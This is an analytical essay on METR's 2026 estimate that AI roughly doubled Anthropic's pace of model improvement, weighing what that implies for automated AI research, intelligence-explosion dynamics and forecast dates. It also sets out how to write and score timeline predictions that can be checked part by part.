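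## What faster AI research in 2026 says about the mechanism and the date

By 2026 AI was doing enough research at Anthropic that outsiders looked for an effect on the company's progress. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier in response. It is less clear whether they should also become more confident that AI research will keep speeding itself up, because most of METR's evidence is about what AI has already done.

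### METR's evidence

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

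The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The acceleration is visible mainly because METR could include internal models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

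The 95% interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its method of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR explained the 1.4 in two ways: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of these benchmarks.

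METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI mostly helped people, and it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

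Unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement with known weaknesses, the 80% is the judgement of a few well-informed people, and outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind it. Bot Mutiny lists what Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. METR's staff had better evidence than the public has, but they warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

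Together, the two figures imply that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which matches the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

AI has to make a company's researchers much more than twice as fast to double the company's progress. Cotra shows this in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute grows through both, and only algorithms sped up. If algorithms normally supply a share a of the growth, then multiplying total growth by P requires them to improve faster by a factor of

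k = 1 + (P − 1) / a

For P = 2, k is 3 if algorithms supply half the growth and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

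The last step takes into account that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift might need to be about 10 after several months.

An uplift of 10 here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including the thinking and the meetings. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. A company has a serial acceleration of 4 if it would be equally happy to keep its AI or to go without AI and have staff who get four hours of work done in every hour.

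The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 2, k is between 2.05 and 2.4, and k² is between 4.2 and 5.8. A model by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight than compute (exponents of 0.55 and 0.45), which lowers the requirement to between 3.7 and 4.9. These figures leave out the third step, but they show that METR's findings are compatible with an uplift of about half of Cotra's.

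### When the feedback loop speeds up

An AI that makes researchers five or ten times as fast brings full automation of research closer. It doesn't follow that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these two conclusions by dividing the feedback loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour, counting both its amount and its quality.
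2. More labour increases total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate even if compute stays fixed. The equations from the compute-slowdown model can express the condition. Let e₁ be the percentage by which research labour rises when algorithms improve by 1%, and e₂ the percentage by which total effort rises when labour rises by 1%. The growth rate of algorithms is proportional to effort^λ / A^β, where A is their efficiency. With compute fixed, effort is proportional to A^(e₁e₂), so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λe₁e₂ − β). It rises as algorithms improve if

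e₁ × e₂ × e₃ > 1, where e₃ = λ/β

If the product is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, and growth slows unless the company adds compute. If the product is above 1, growth accelerates until something else limits it.

If e₂ is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, and e₃ is 0.95, the estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues used, this requires e₁ to exceed 1.9. Combining the two values gives only a rough illustration, because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that only compute drives algorithmic progress. Once AI does all the research, an algorithm that halves the computation needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which by itself makes e₁ about 1. Better judgement and skill would have to supply the remaining 0.9.

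The METR evidence is most relevant to the first stage. Davidson was surprised by how much extra labour Anthropic seemed to get from about two years' worth of progress on the index, and he now considers this stage much stronger than he used to.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Some economists hold that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against that view. The first version of his essay said it ruled that view out. The weaker wording is better, since compute for experiments may have grown faster even though training compute did not.

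A more moderate version of the bottleneck view could still be right. Labour and compute may substitute for each other fairly well now but much less well when labour is a hundred times more plentiful. In that case, e₂ would fall towards zero and compute would cap the speed-up at perhaps several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them on a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

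For the third stage, Davidson notes that some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier. So someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has more reason to think that effort has become more productive, unless other inputs also sped up.

Overall, he updates strongly towards earlier automation of AI research and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which he thinks "could still go either way". This seems about right. Suppose someone gave a 40% chance that the loop can accelerate on fixed compute, and thinks a speed-up as large as METR's is twice as likely if it can as if it can't. Bayes' rule raises the 40% to 57%. That is a substantial change, but much doubt remains, because a loop that later stalls could also have sped up research in 2026.

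Even a loop that doesn't meet the condition speeds up progress for a while. In his first version, Davidson estimated that fully automating AI research would give a two- to threefold speed-up without sustained acceleration. A forecaster could therefore give early dates for very capable AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project made the largest public change to its forecast. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They called METR's report the biggest influence on the change, and calculated that an acceleration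 of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

They used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid 2028 |
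| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date becomes later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that estimate implies slower growth than in most of the selected runs.

At least three of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates for SAR depend only on recent trends continuing. The forecast for TED-AI depends more on that acceleration, since SAR would have to turn its research ability into much broader skills within months.

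The straight-line method is also less sensitive to METR's estimate than one might think. If reaching SAR takes 12 months from September 2026 at 1.9 times the old pace, it would take about 23 months at the old pace. At 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, SAR would arrive around January 2028, and at 1.1 times, around the end of May 2028. The bigger uncertainty is how far today's AI is from SAR. Estimating that distance involves some guesswork about AI's research taste, and its current level is inferred partly from the speed-up. In the median selected run, AI's taste in September already matched that of a median researcher at the company.

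The methods agree fairly well, but nearly all rely on Anthropic's data, and two use what the company or its staff say about AI's contribution. If those sources exaggerate, the dates in several rows of the table will all be too early.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When a measurement leads to an update this large, probably the forecast was too narrow, the measurement is too high, or both.

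A forecaster who trusts both their prior estimate and the measurement should settle on a value between them. Suppose they previously estimated a speed-up of 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and they treat METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval around its estimate of 2. If the speed-up's excess over 1 is log-normally distributed and AI's share of the acceleration is known exactly, combining the prior with a measured 1.7 gives about 1.4. Selecting runs that match 1.7 instead treats the measurement as exact.

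Forecasters have good reasons to settle closer to 1.7. METR's staff saw evidence they could not publish, and the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts had already proved too narrow. But forecasters who adopt the full 1.7 should say that they have largely abandoned their earlier expectations, rather than present the new date as the old model's output.

### Whether AI or compute caused the acceleration

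The writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. Cotra's arithmetic assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend.

In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to the trend multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Since algorithms supply only part of overall progress, overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.24, without any contribution from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very likely made such an increase in experimental compute. When researchers get more productive, each chip they use to test ideas becomes more valuable, so a sensible company gives them more chips.

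A follow-up paper, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), estimates AI's share of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also scales its research compute by K, software progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that speed-up comes from labour and 45% from compute. If both are part of the 80% that METR credited to AI, AI labour accounts for 44% of the total (55% of 80%), consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

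This may not contradict METR's guess, since the two are about slightly different things. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also caused the acceleration from those chips. But the condition for an intelligence explosion holds compute fixed, so that acceleration doesn't count as AI's contribution when judging whether the condition is met.

Tadepalli's point removes much of the evidence for a strong first stage of the mechanism. It also removes the reason for thinking that effort has become more productive, because Davidson's argument made an exception for cases where experimental compute sped up.

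It matters less for dates in the next year if Anthropic can keep adding compute for experiments. The company can shift chips from training or serving customers only once, and after that its compute for experiments can grow only as fast as its total supply. If most of the acceleration came from such a shift, the pace could fall back in 2027 even as AI keeps improving.

### Whether the uplift is believable

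Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers close to ten times as fast. The highest figure, 12 times, comes from informal Slack polls in which staff reacted with emojis to show how much the latest model sped them up. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier used a factor of 7, which in Greenblatt's model is enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6.

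He now thinks that even a serial acceleration of 7 has absurd consequences. If it is worth as much as the compute a company would give up for it, then 7^0.55 × c^0.45 = 1, where c is the share of compute left. This gives c = 0.09, so Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best AI. By a similar calculation, it would rather fire 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects Anthropic would disagree.

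When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this implies a serial acceleration of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the uplift over working without AI must therefore be higher than 1.3. OpenAI's researchers may also get less out of AI than Anthropic's do. But both differences would have to be large to explain the gap between 1.3 and 7. People may also say "12 times" without accepting what that figure implies for their colleagues' jobs.

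Other estimates fall in between. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 if the quality and wordiness of the code haven't changed. Kwa works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues reject. METR (2026) surveyed AI users, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. They put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

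| Evidence | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls at Anthropic | 12 | Work without AI |
| Cotra's arithmetic | about 10 | Work without AI |
| Anthropic's code output | more than 2 | Work before coding agents |
| Value of work in METR's survey | 1.4–2 | Work without AI tools |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-offs | about 1.3 | Work with GPT-5.2 |

Most of these figures are well below what Cotra's arithmetic requires. They are easiest to reconcile with METR's findings if the acceleration is real, the uplift is perhaps 2 to 5, and experimental compute contributes a lot. A lower uplift also means that AI is further from replacing researchers, so this objection applies to the date of SAR as well as to the feedback loop.

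### Google DeepMind's progress

If AI's help with research now determines how fast a company improves, the companies with the best internal models should increase their lead. But Google DeepMind seems to have caught up. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tadepalli no longer expected it to compete. By November, its Gemini 4 models were competitive again.

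DeepMind's own findings don't suggest that AI drove this recovery. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of the company's research and development, with humans still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the work from end to end. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic.

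DeepMind's report shows that one leading company could keep pace without a measured acceleration of its own. It doesn't refute METR's report, because DeepMind's AI may have been less useful for research than Anthropic's, and a company with enough compute can catch up without much help from AI. Tadepalli complains that people's updates have been "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who moved their dates earlier because of Anthropic should have been prepared to move them somewhat later because of DeepMind.

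### From research to every other field

Tadepalli's remaining objection is to the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that it will soon match experts in everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody has collected, or on tasks where it takes years to find out whether a decision was good. METR looked only at AI research, and its benchmark results cover well-specified tasks. Tadepalli has no firm view on how serious this obstacle is, but argues that someone who expected it before November has learned nothing since that should change their mind.

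This is mostly right. A SAR could look for ways to learn from less data, so faster research should help somewhat. But it couldn't shorten a five-year medical trial, and METR's evidence doesn't show how often expertise depends on results that take that long.

A forecaster can estimate the step from SAR to TED-AI separately. Suppose two people each give a 70% chance that SAR arrives by the end of 2027. One thinks TED-AI would then have a 70% chance of arriving by the same date, and the other thinks 30%. Assuming TED-AI can't come before SAR, their overall forecasts for TED-AI by then are 49% and 21%. The first is within the AI Futures Project's range and the second is well below it, although the two people agree about AI research.

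### Measurements that would settle the disputes

Each of these disagreements predicts something that companies or evaluators could measure.

| Question | Measurement | Result that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic's progress really doubled? | Scores of old and new models from several companies on fresh, difficult tests | Growth since October 2025 is close to the earlier rate |
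| Did AI or compute cause the acceleration? | Compute used for experiments each month since early 2025 | It rose above trend as much as researchers' productivity did |
| How large is the uplift? | Research teams work without AI for some weeks, chosen at random | Output falls by a quarter, not by 80 or 90% |
| Can the loop accelerate on fixed compute? | Algorithmic progress by teams whose compute stays flat while their AI improves | The rate stays level or falls |
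| Does other expertise follow quickly? | Time between AI matching top AI researchers and matching top experts in fields with slow feedback | The gap is years long and doesn't shrink |

The experiment on uplift would be the most informative for the effort it takes. Without AI, output would fall by 90% if the uplift is 10, but by only 23% if it is 1.3. Even a small, noisy trial could distinguish between these. Teams that have built their work around AI would do unusually badly at first, so the trial would need to last long enough for them to adjust. A company racing its competitors may not want to slow any team down for that long.

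Records of compute should be easier to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. Anthropic gave a snapshot of its own figures and plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations. A snapshot can't show whether experiments gained compute after October 2025, so the evaluators would also need the monthly figures from before the acceleration. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

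Better tests of capability may be the hardest to produce, given the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Forecasters may also be unable to answer the question about fixed compute clearly until AI does most of the research, which would be too late to help them predict the date of automation. Until then, human labour and growing chip supplies will affect every measurement of the loop.

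## Writing a claim that can be checked part by part

Measurements can settle a dispute about timelines only if forecasters said beforehand what they expected to see. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has shown how to add such expectations to someone else's prediction, and the AI Futures Project has included them in its own.

### Making Anthropic's prediction precise

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt's November 2025 essay for Redwood Research made this prediction specific enough to be proved false. He inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific research at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. If AI obviously can't do any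 of these by the start of July 2027, he considers the prediction false. He interpreted Anthropic as giving the prediction a probability of about 50%.

He also worked out what should happen before March 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level that the AI 2027 scenario gave for June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 months, so he compressed them to about 60% of their length.

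| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | not comparable | Does virtually all research engineering |

AI would then do virtually all AI research by February 2027 and become powerful AI in March.

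Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far above trend. Extrapolating METR's time horizon to the end of 2026 gave about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row.

The December row has not come true. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI found in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running AI models. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention. By these figures, AI may not even have reached the March row. But Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times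 as fast at coding, which is ahead of the June row. The companies and tasks differ, and staff may exaggerate, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Greenblatt's forecast has a mixed record. His description of what AI could do by December looks about right, or slightly too high by OpenAI's figures. But METR measured an 80% time horizon of more than 3 hours in May, and its November estimate of how much AI had sped up research was well above what he expected.

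Anthropic's prediction can still come true before July, but that would be early even by the AI Futures Project's November estimates. Most of those estimates put SAR in July 2027 or later, and Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI requires more than a SAR.

Greenblatt also said he would raise his 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were about three times as fast and AI usually completed multi-week tasks. Judging by the staff survey, engineers did become that much faster, but AI did not usually complete multi-week tasks. His rule left this case to judgement. A forecaster whose rule depends on two measurements should say what to conclude if they disagree.

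### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The AI Futures Project had already written a detailed scenario, so it could compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a quantity a pace of 1 if it is on schedule and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026, and by August the group put it at roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

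Dividing the time that the scenario allowed by the pace gives a new date. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and has AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that period, January 2027, was 21 months away. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, which put the whole period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

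The result depends heavily on the measure and the averaging method. The dates in the next table use the simple division, without the allowance for slower growth.

| Basis for the pace in February 2026 | Pace | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, against a central path from the April 2025 model | 1.04 | December 2026 |
| Median of individual predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |
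| Mean of individual predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, against the graph first published | 0.66 | December 2027 |
| Lowest average across categories of prediction | 0.58 | April 2028 |

The time horizon appears twice because the published graph contained an error. Both rows use the same measurement, but the choice of path moves the date by a year. Other measures also gave mixed results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

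In February, one measure, the speed-up of AI research, was behind schedule, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it started. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of schedule.

In the same month, Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by looking at work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, AI 2027's task horizon was more than 110 times as long as the one the companies' AI managed on internal work. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 110 is a delay of about 27 months. Some of the gap is probably not delay, because real tasks can be ambiguous or impossible, and a few impossible tasks greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The growth rate is better evidence, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.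 However, that is only four months, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

Even on one measure, equal steps may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rate of doubling could therefore change even if the pace of AI research stayed the same.

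Stretching the whole path evenly is also a problem, because people still did most AI research in 2025. The pace that year tested the early part of the scenario but provided little evidence about the later part, which depends on AI speeding up its own development. Graders should therefore choose their measures and weights in advance, and grade the feedback loop separately from the progress that leads up to it.

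### A complete claim

Forecaster A, from the earlier example, was 90% confident in the mechanism and gave a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if the mechanism works. The next table expands this into a full claim that relies on the scaling argument. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | What A commits to |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Working alone, AI does at least as well as a top professional on 95% of 400 remote projects, drawn at random from 40 occupations and graded by experts who don't know who did the work |
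| Mechanism | More effective compute predictably yields more capable AI; 90% that this leads to the milestone |
| Inputs | 60% that the leading company's computing power grows at least 2.5 times a year from 2027 to 2030, or until the milestone arrives |
| Date if inputs stay on trend | 55% by the end of 2030, if the mechanism works |
| Date if inputs slow | 17.5% by the end of 2030, if the mechanism works |
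| Other routes | 2% by the end of 2030, if the mechanism does not work |
| Trigger | Outside evaluators find that AI leads half the research tasks at a leading company; even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Lead time | Median of two years from the trigger to the milestone, with an 80% range from eight months to six years |
| Result against the mechanism | Two successive tenfold increases in effective compute each raise AI's success rate on the projects by less than two percentage points, while it is still below 80% |

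The two input paths combine to give A's original figure:

0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.175 = 0.40

The overall chance is still about 36% after accounting for the other routes and confidence in the mechanism. For simplicity, A assumes that inputs are equally likely to stay on trend whether or not the mechanism works, though investors would probably spend less if it didn't.

The milestone requires AI to work alone because help from people can hide what the AI can't do by itself. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" on time. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't limit how much direction people may give, so a system could meet it while finishing fewer than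 half of much shorter tasks on its own.

The projects should also include work that computers can't grade automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

Before the forecast date, a test can also become too imprecise to check the forecast. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast was too low, but the measurement had become less precise than the forecast. A forecaster should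 therefore name a replacement test, or someone to choose one, before AI becomes too capable for the original to measure precisely.

Evaluators can't rely only on a company's classification of its own work to check the trigger. They could add experiments like METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which randomly assigned people to the models. A should also attach an action to the trigger, such as a one-year project to strengthen safeguards. If the logarithm of the lead time is normally distributed, A's range implies that such a project, started immediately, would have about a 79% chance of finishing before the milestone.

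A used tenfold increases in effective compute, rather than years, to define the result that would count against the mechanism, so a chip shortage can't produce that result. But A must measure algorithmic efficiency on tests other than the projects. Otherwise, a stall on the projects would lower the estimate of effective compute, and the tenfold increase would seem not to have happened.

### Scoring the parts

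The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Someone who believes that an event has probability p but reports r has an expected score of

p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

This is highest when r = p, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Fithian used several proper scoring rules to compare methods of estimating time horizons, testing each method on data that wasn't used to fit it.

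The score for a date forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the year in which the milestone arrives. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the time of scoring, the score is the logarithm of the total probability given to later years and to never. Suppose A gives 4% to 2027, 8% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 13% to 2030, while a bolder rival gives those years 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%.

| What happens | A's score | Rival's score |
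|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2028 | −2.53 | −0.92 |
| Arrival in 2030 | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| No arrival by the end of 2030 | −0.45 | −2.30 |

The rival does much better if AI arrives in 2028 and much worse if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. A forecaster who gives zero probability to the year AI arrives scores minus infinity. That could happen to forecaster C from the earlier example, who ruled out 2032 to 2040, so forecasters should keep a little probability for surprises.

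Forecasters A and B both gave a headline probability of 36%, so they would get the same score if only the headline were scored. Scoring the forecast about inputs separately from the conditional forecast gives more information. Nobody can directly observe whether a mechanism "works", so A's forecasts have to include any doubts about it before they are scored. A's chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then about 50% if inputs stay on trend and 16% if they slow.

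Suppose inputs slow and nothing arrives. A scores ln(0.40) = −0.92 for the inputs and ln(0.84) = −0.17 for the forecast that assumed slow inputs. The total of −1.09 is the logarithm of the probability that A gave to both outcomes happening together, so splitting the claim doesn't change the overall score. The forecast that assumed inputs on trend is void and should not count as a failure or a success.

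If a forecast's condition is vague, the forecaster can void the forecast when it turns out wrong. Someone whose forecast assumes "no deliberate slowdown" should decide beforehand whether a pause at one company, like OpenAI's in September, is enough to void it. A third party should rule on whether the forecast is void, and the forecaster's record should show how many forecasts were voided. Otherwise, a forecaster could look accurate by voiding most of the misses.

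Triggers need a different test, which is whether they come early enough before the outcome and rarely come when no outcome follows. If evaluators find that a company met A's trigger in mid-2027 and the milestone arrives in 2029, people had two years' warning. If the milestone arrives three months after the finding, the trigger was correct but too late for a one-year project. If the milestone hasn't arrived by mid-2033, the trigger was probably a false alarm, although A's range leaves a 10% chance of a longer wait. If the milestone arrives without the trigger being met, A's trigger failed to predict it.

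An early warning should come while risk is low, so low risk at the time doesn't make a trigger a false alarm. METR and Anthropic agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even if the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. If Anthropic was late to recognise the crossing, that is harder to excuse, and the delay should be subtracted from the warning time.

One trigger for one milestone can't show whether a forecaster generally chooses good triggers. Forecasters can build a record by setting similar triggers for smaller steps, such as AI leading a tenth of the research.

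### What each kind of evidence should change

The next table applies each kind of evidence to A's original claim. It assumes that AI is three times as likely to meet the trigger by mid-2027 when the mechanism works as when it doesn't. It also assumes that the result against the mechanism has a 5% chance when the mechanism works and a 60% chance when it doesn't.

| Evidence | Confidence in the mechanism | Chance by the end of 2030 if it works | Overall chance by then |
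|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Inputs slow | 90% | 17.5% | 16% |
| AI meets the trigger in mid-2027 | 96% | 74% | 72% |
| Result against the mechanism | 43% | 40% or less | 18% or less |
| Nothing by the end of 2030, inputs on trend | 81% | none | none |
| Nothing by the end of 2030, inputs slow | 88% | none | none |

A would arrive at almost the same headline probability after an input slowdown as after a result against the mechanism, but for different reasons. After a slowdown, A would still expect the milestone eventually and could move the date earlier if investment recovered. After a result against the mechanism, A should doubt that more compute would help much.

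However, if investors cut spending because bigger models disappointed them, the models' results are evidence against the mechanism. A should lower confidence in the mechanism because of those results, but not lower it again because spending fell.

A missed milestone lowers confidence in the mechanism more if inputs stayed on trend, because the inputs supposedly needed were then available. Even so, A's confidence falls only to 81%, since A had given a 45% chance that the milestone would take longer than that. The result against the mechanism would be much stronger evidence than a missed milestone, and it could appear years before 2030.

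Meeting the trigger early should mainly change the expected date. A's confidence in the mechanism was already 90%, so it can't rise much, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 nearly doubles. That chance might rise further, because an early trigger also suggests a shorter lead time. If six years then passed without the milestone, A's confidence in the mechanism would fall from 96% to about 74%, assuming a 5% chance of arrival by another route in that time.

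Greenblatt's 2025 forecasts show this in practice. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that progress that year had been faster than the historical rate, but without the big jump he had thought possible. He cut his chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. For the start of 2033, he cut it only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress also made him more confident that the trend would continue.

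He had divided the path to automated AI research into steps, so readers could see which steps the evidence affected. He gave a 25% chance that AI would do one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He expected that automating research engineering would then probably take more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research roughly another three to 18 months. METR's time horizon has since grown faster than he assumed, and the recent trend reaches one-month tasks only a few months after his date. A reader who trusts that trend can raise the 25% without changing the estimates for the later steps.
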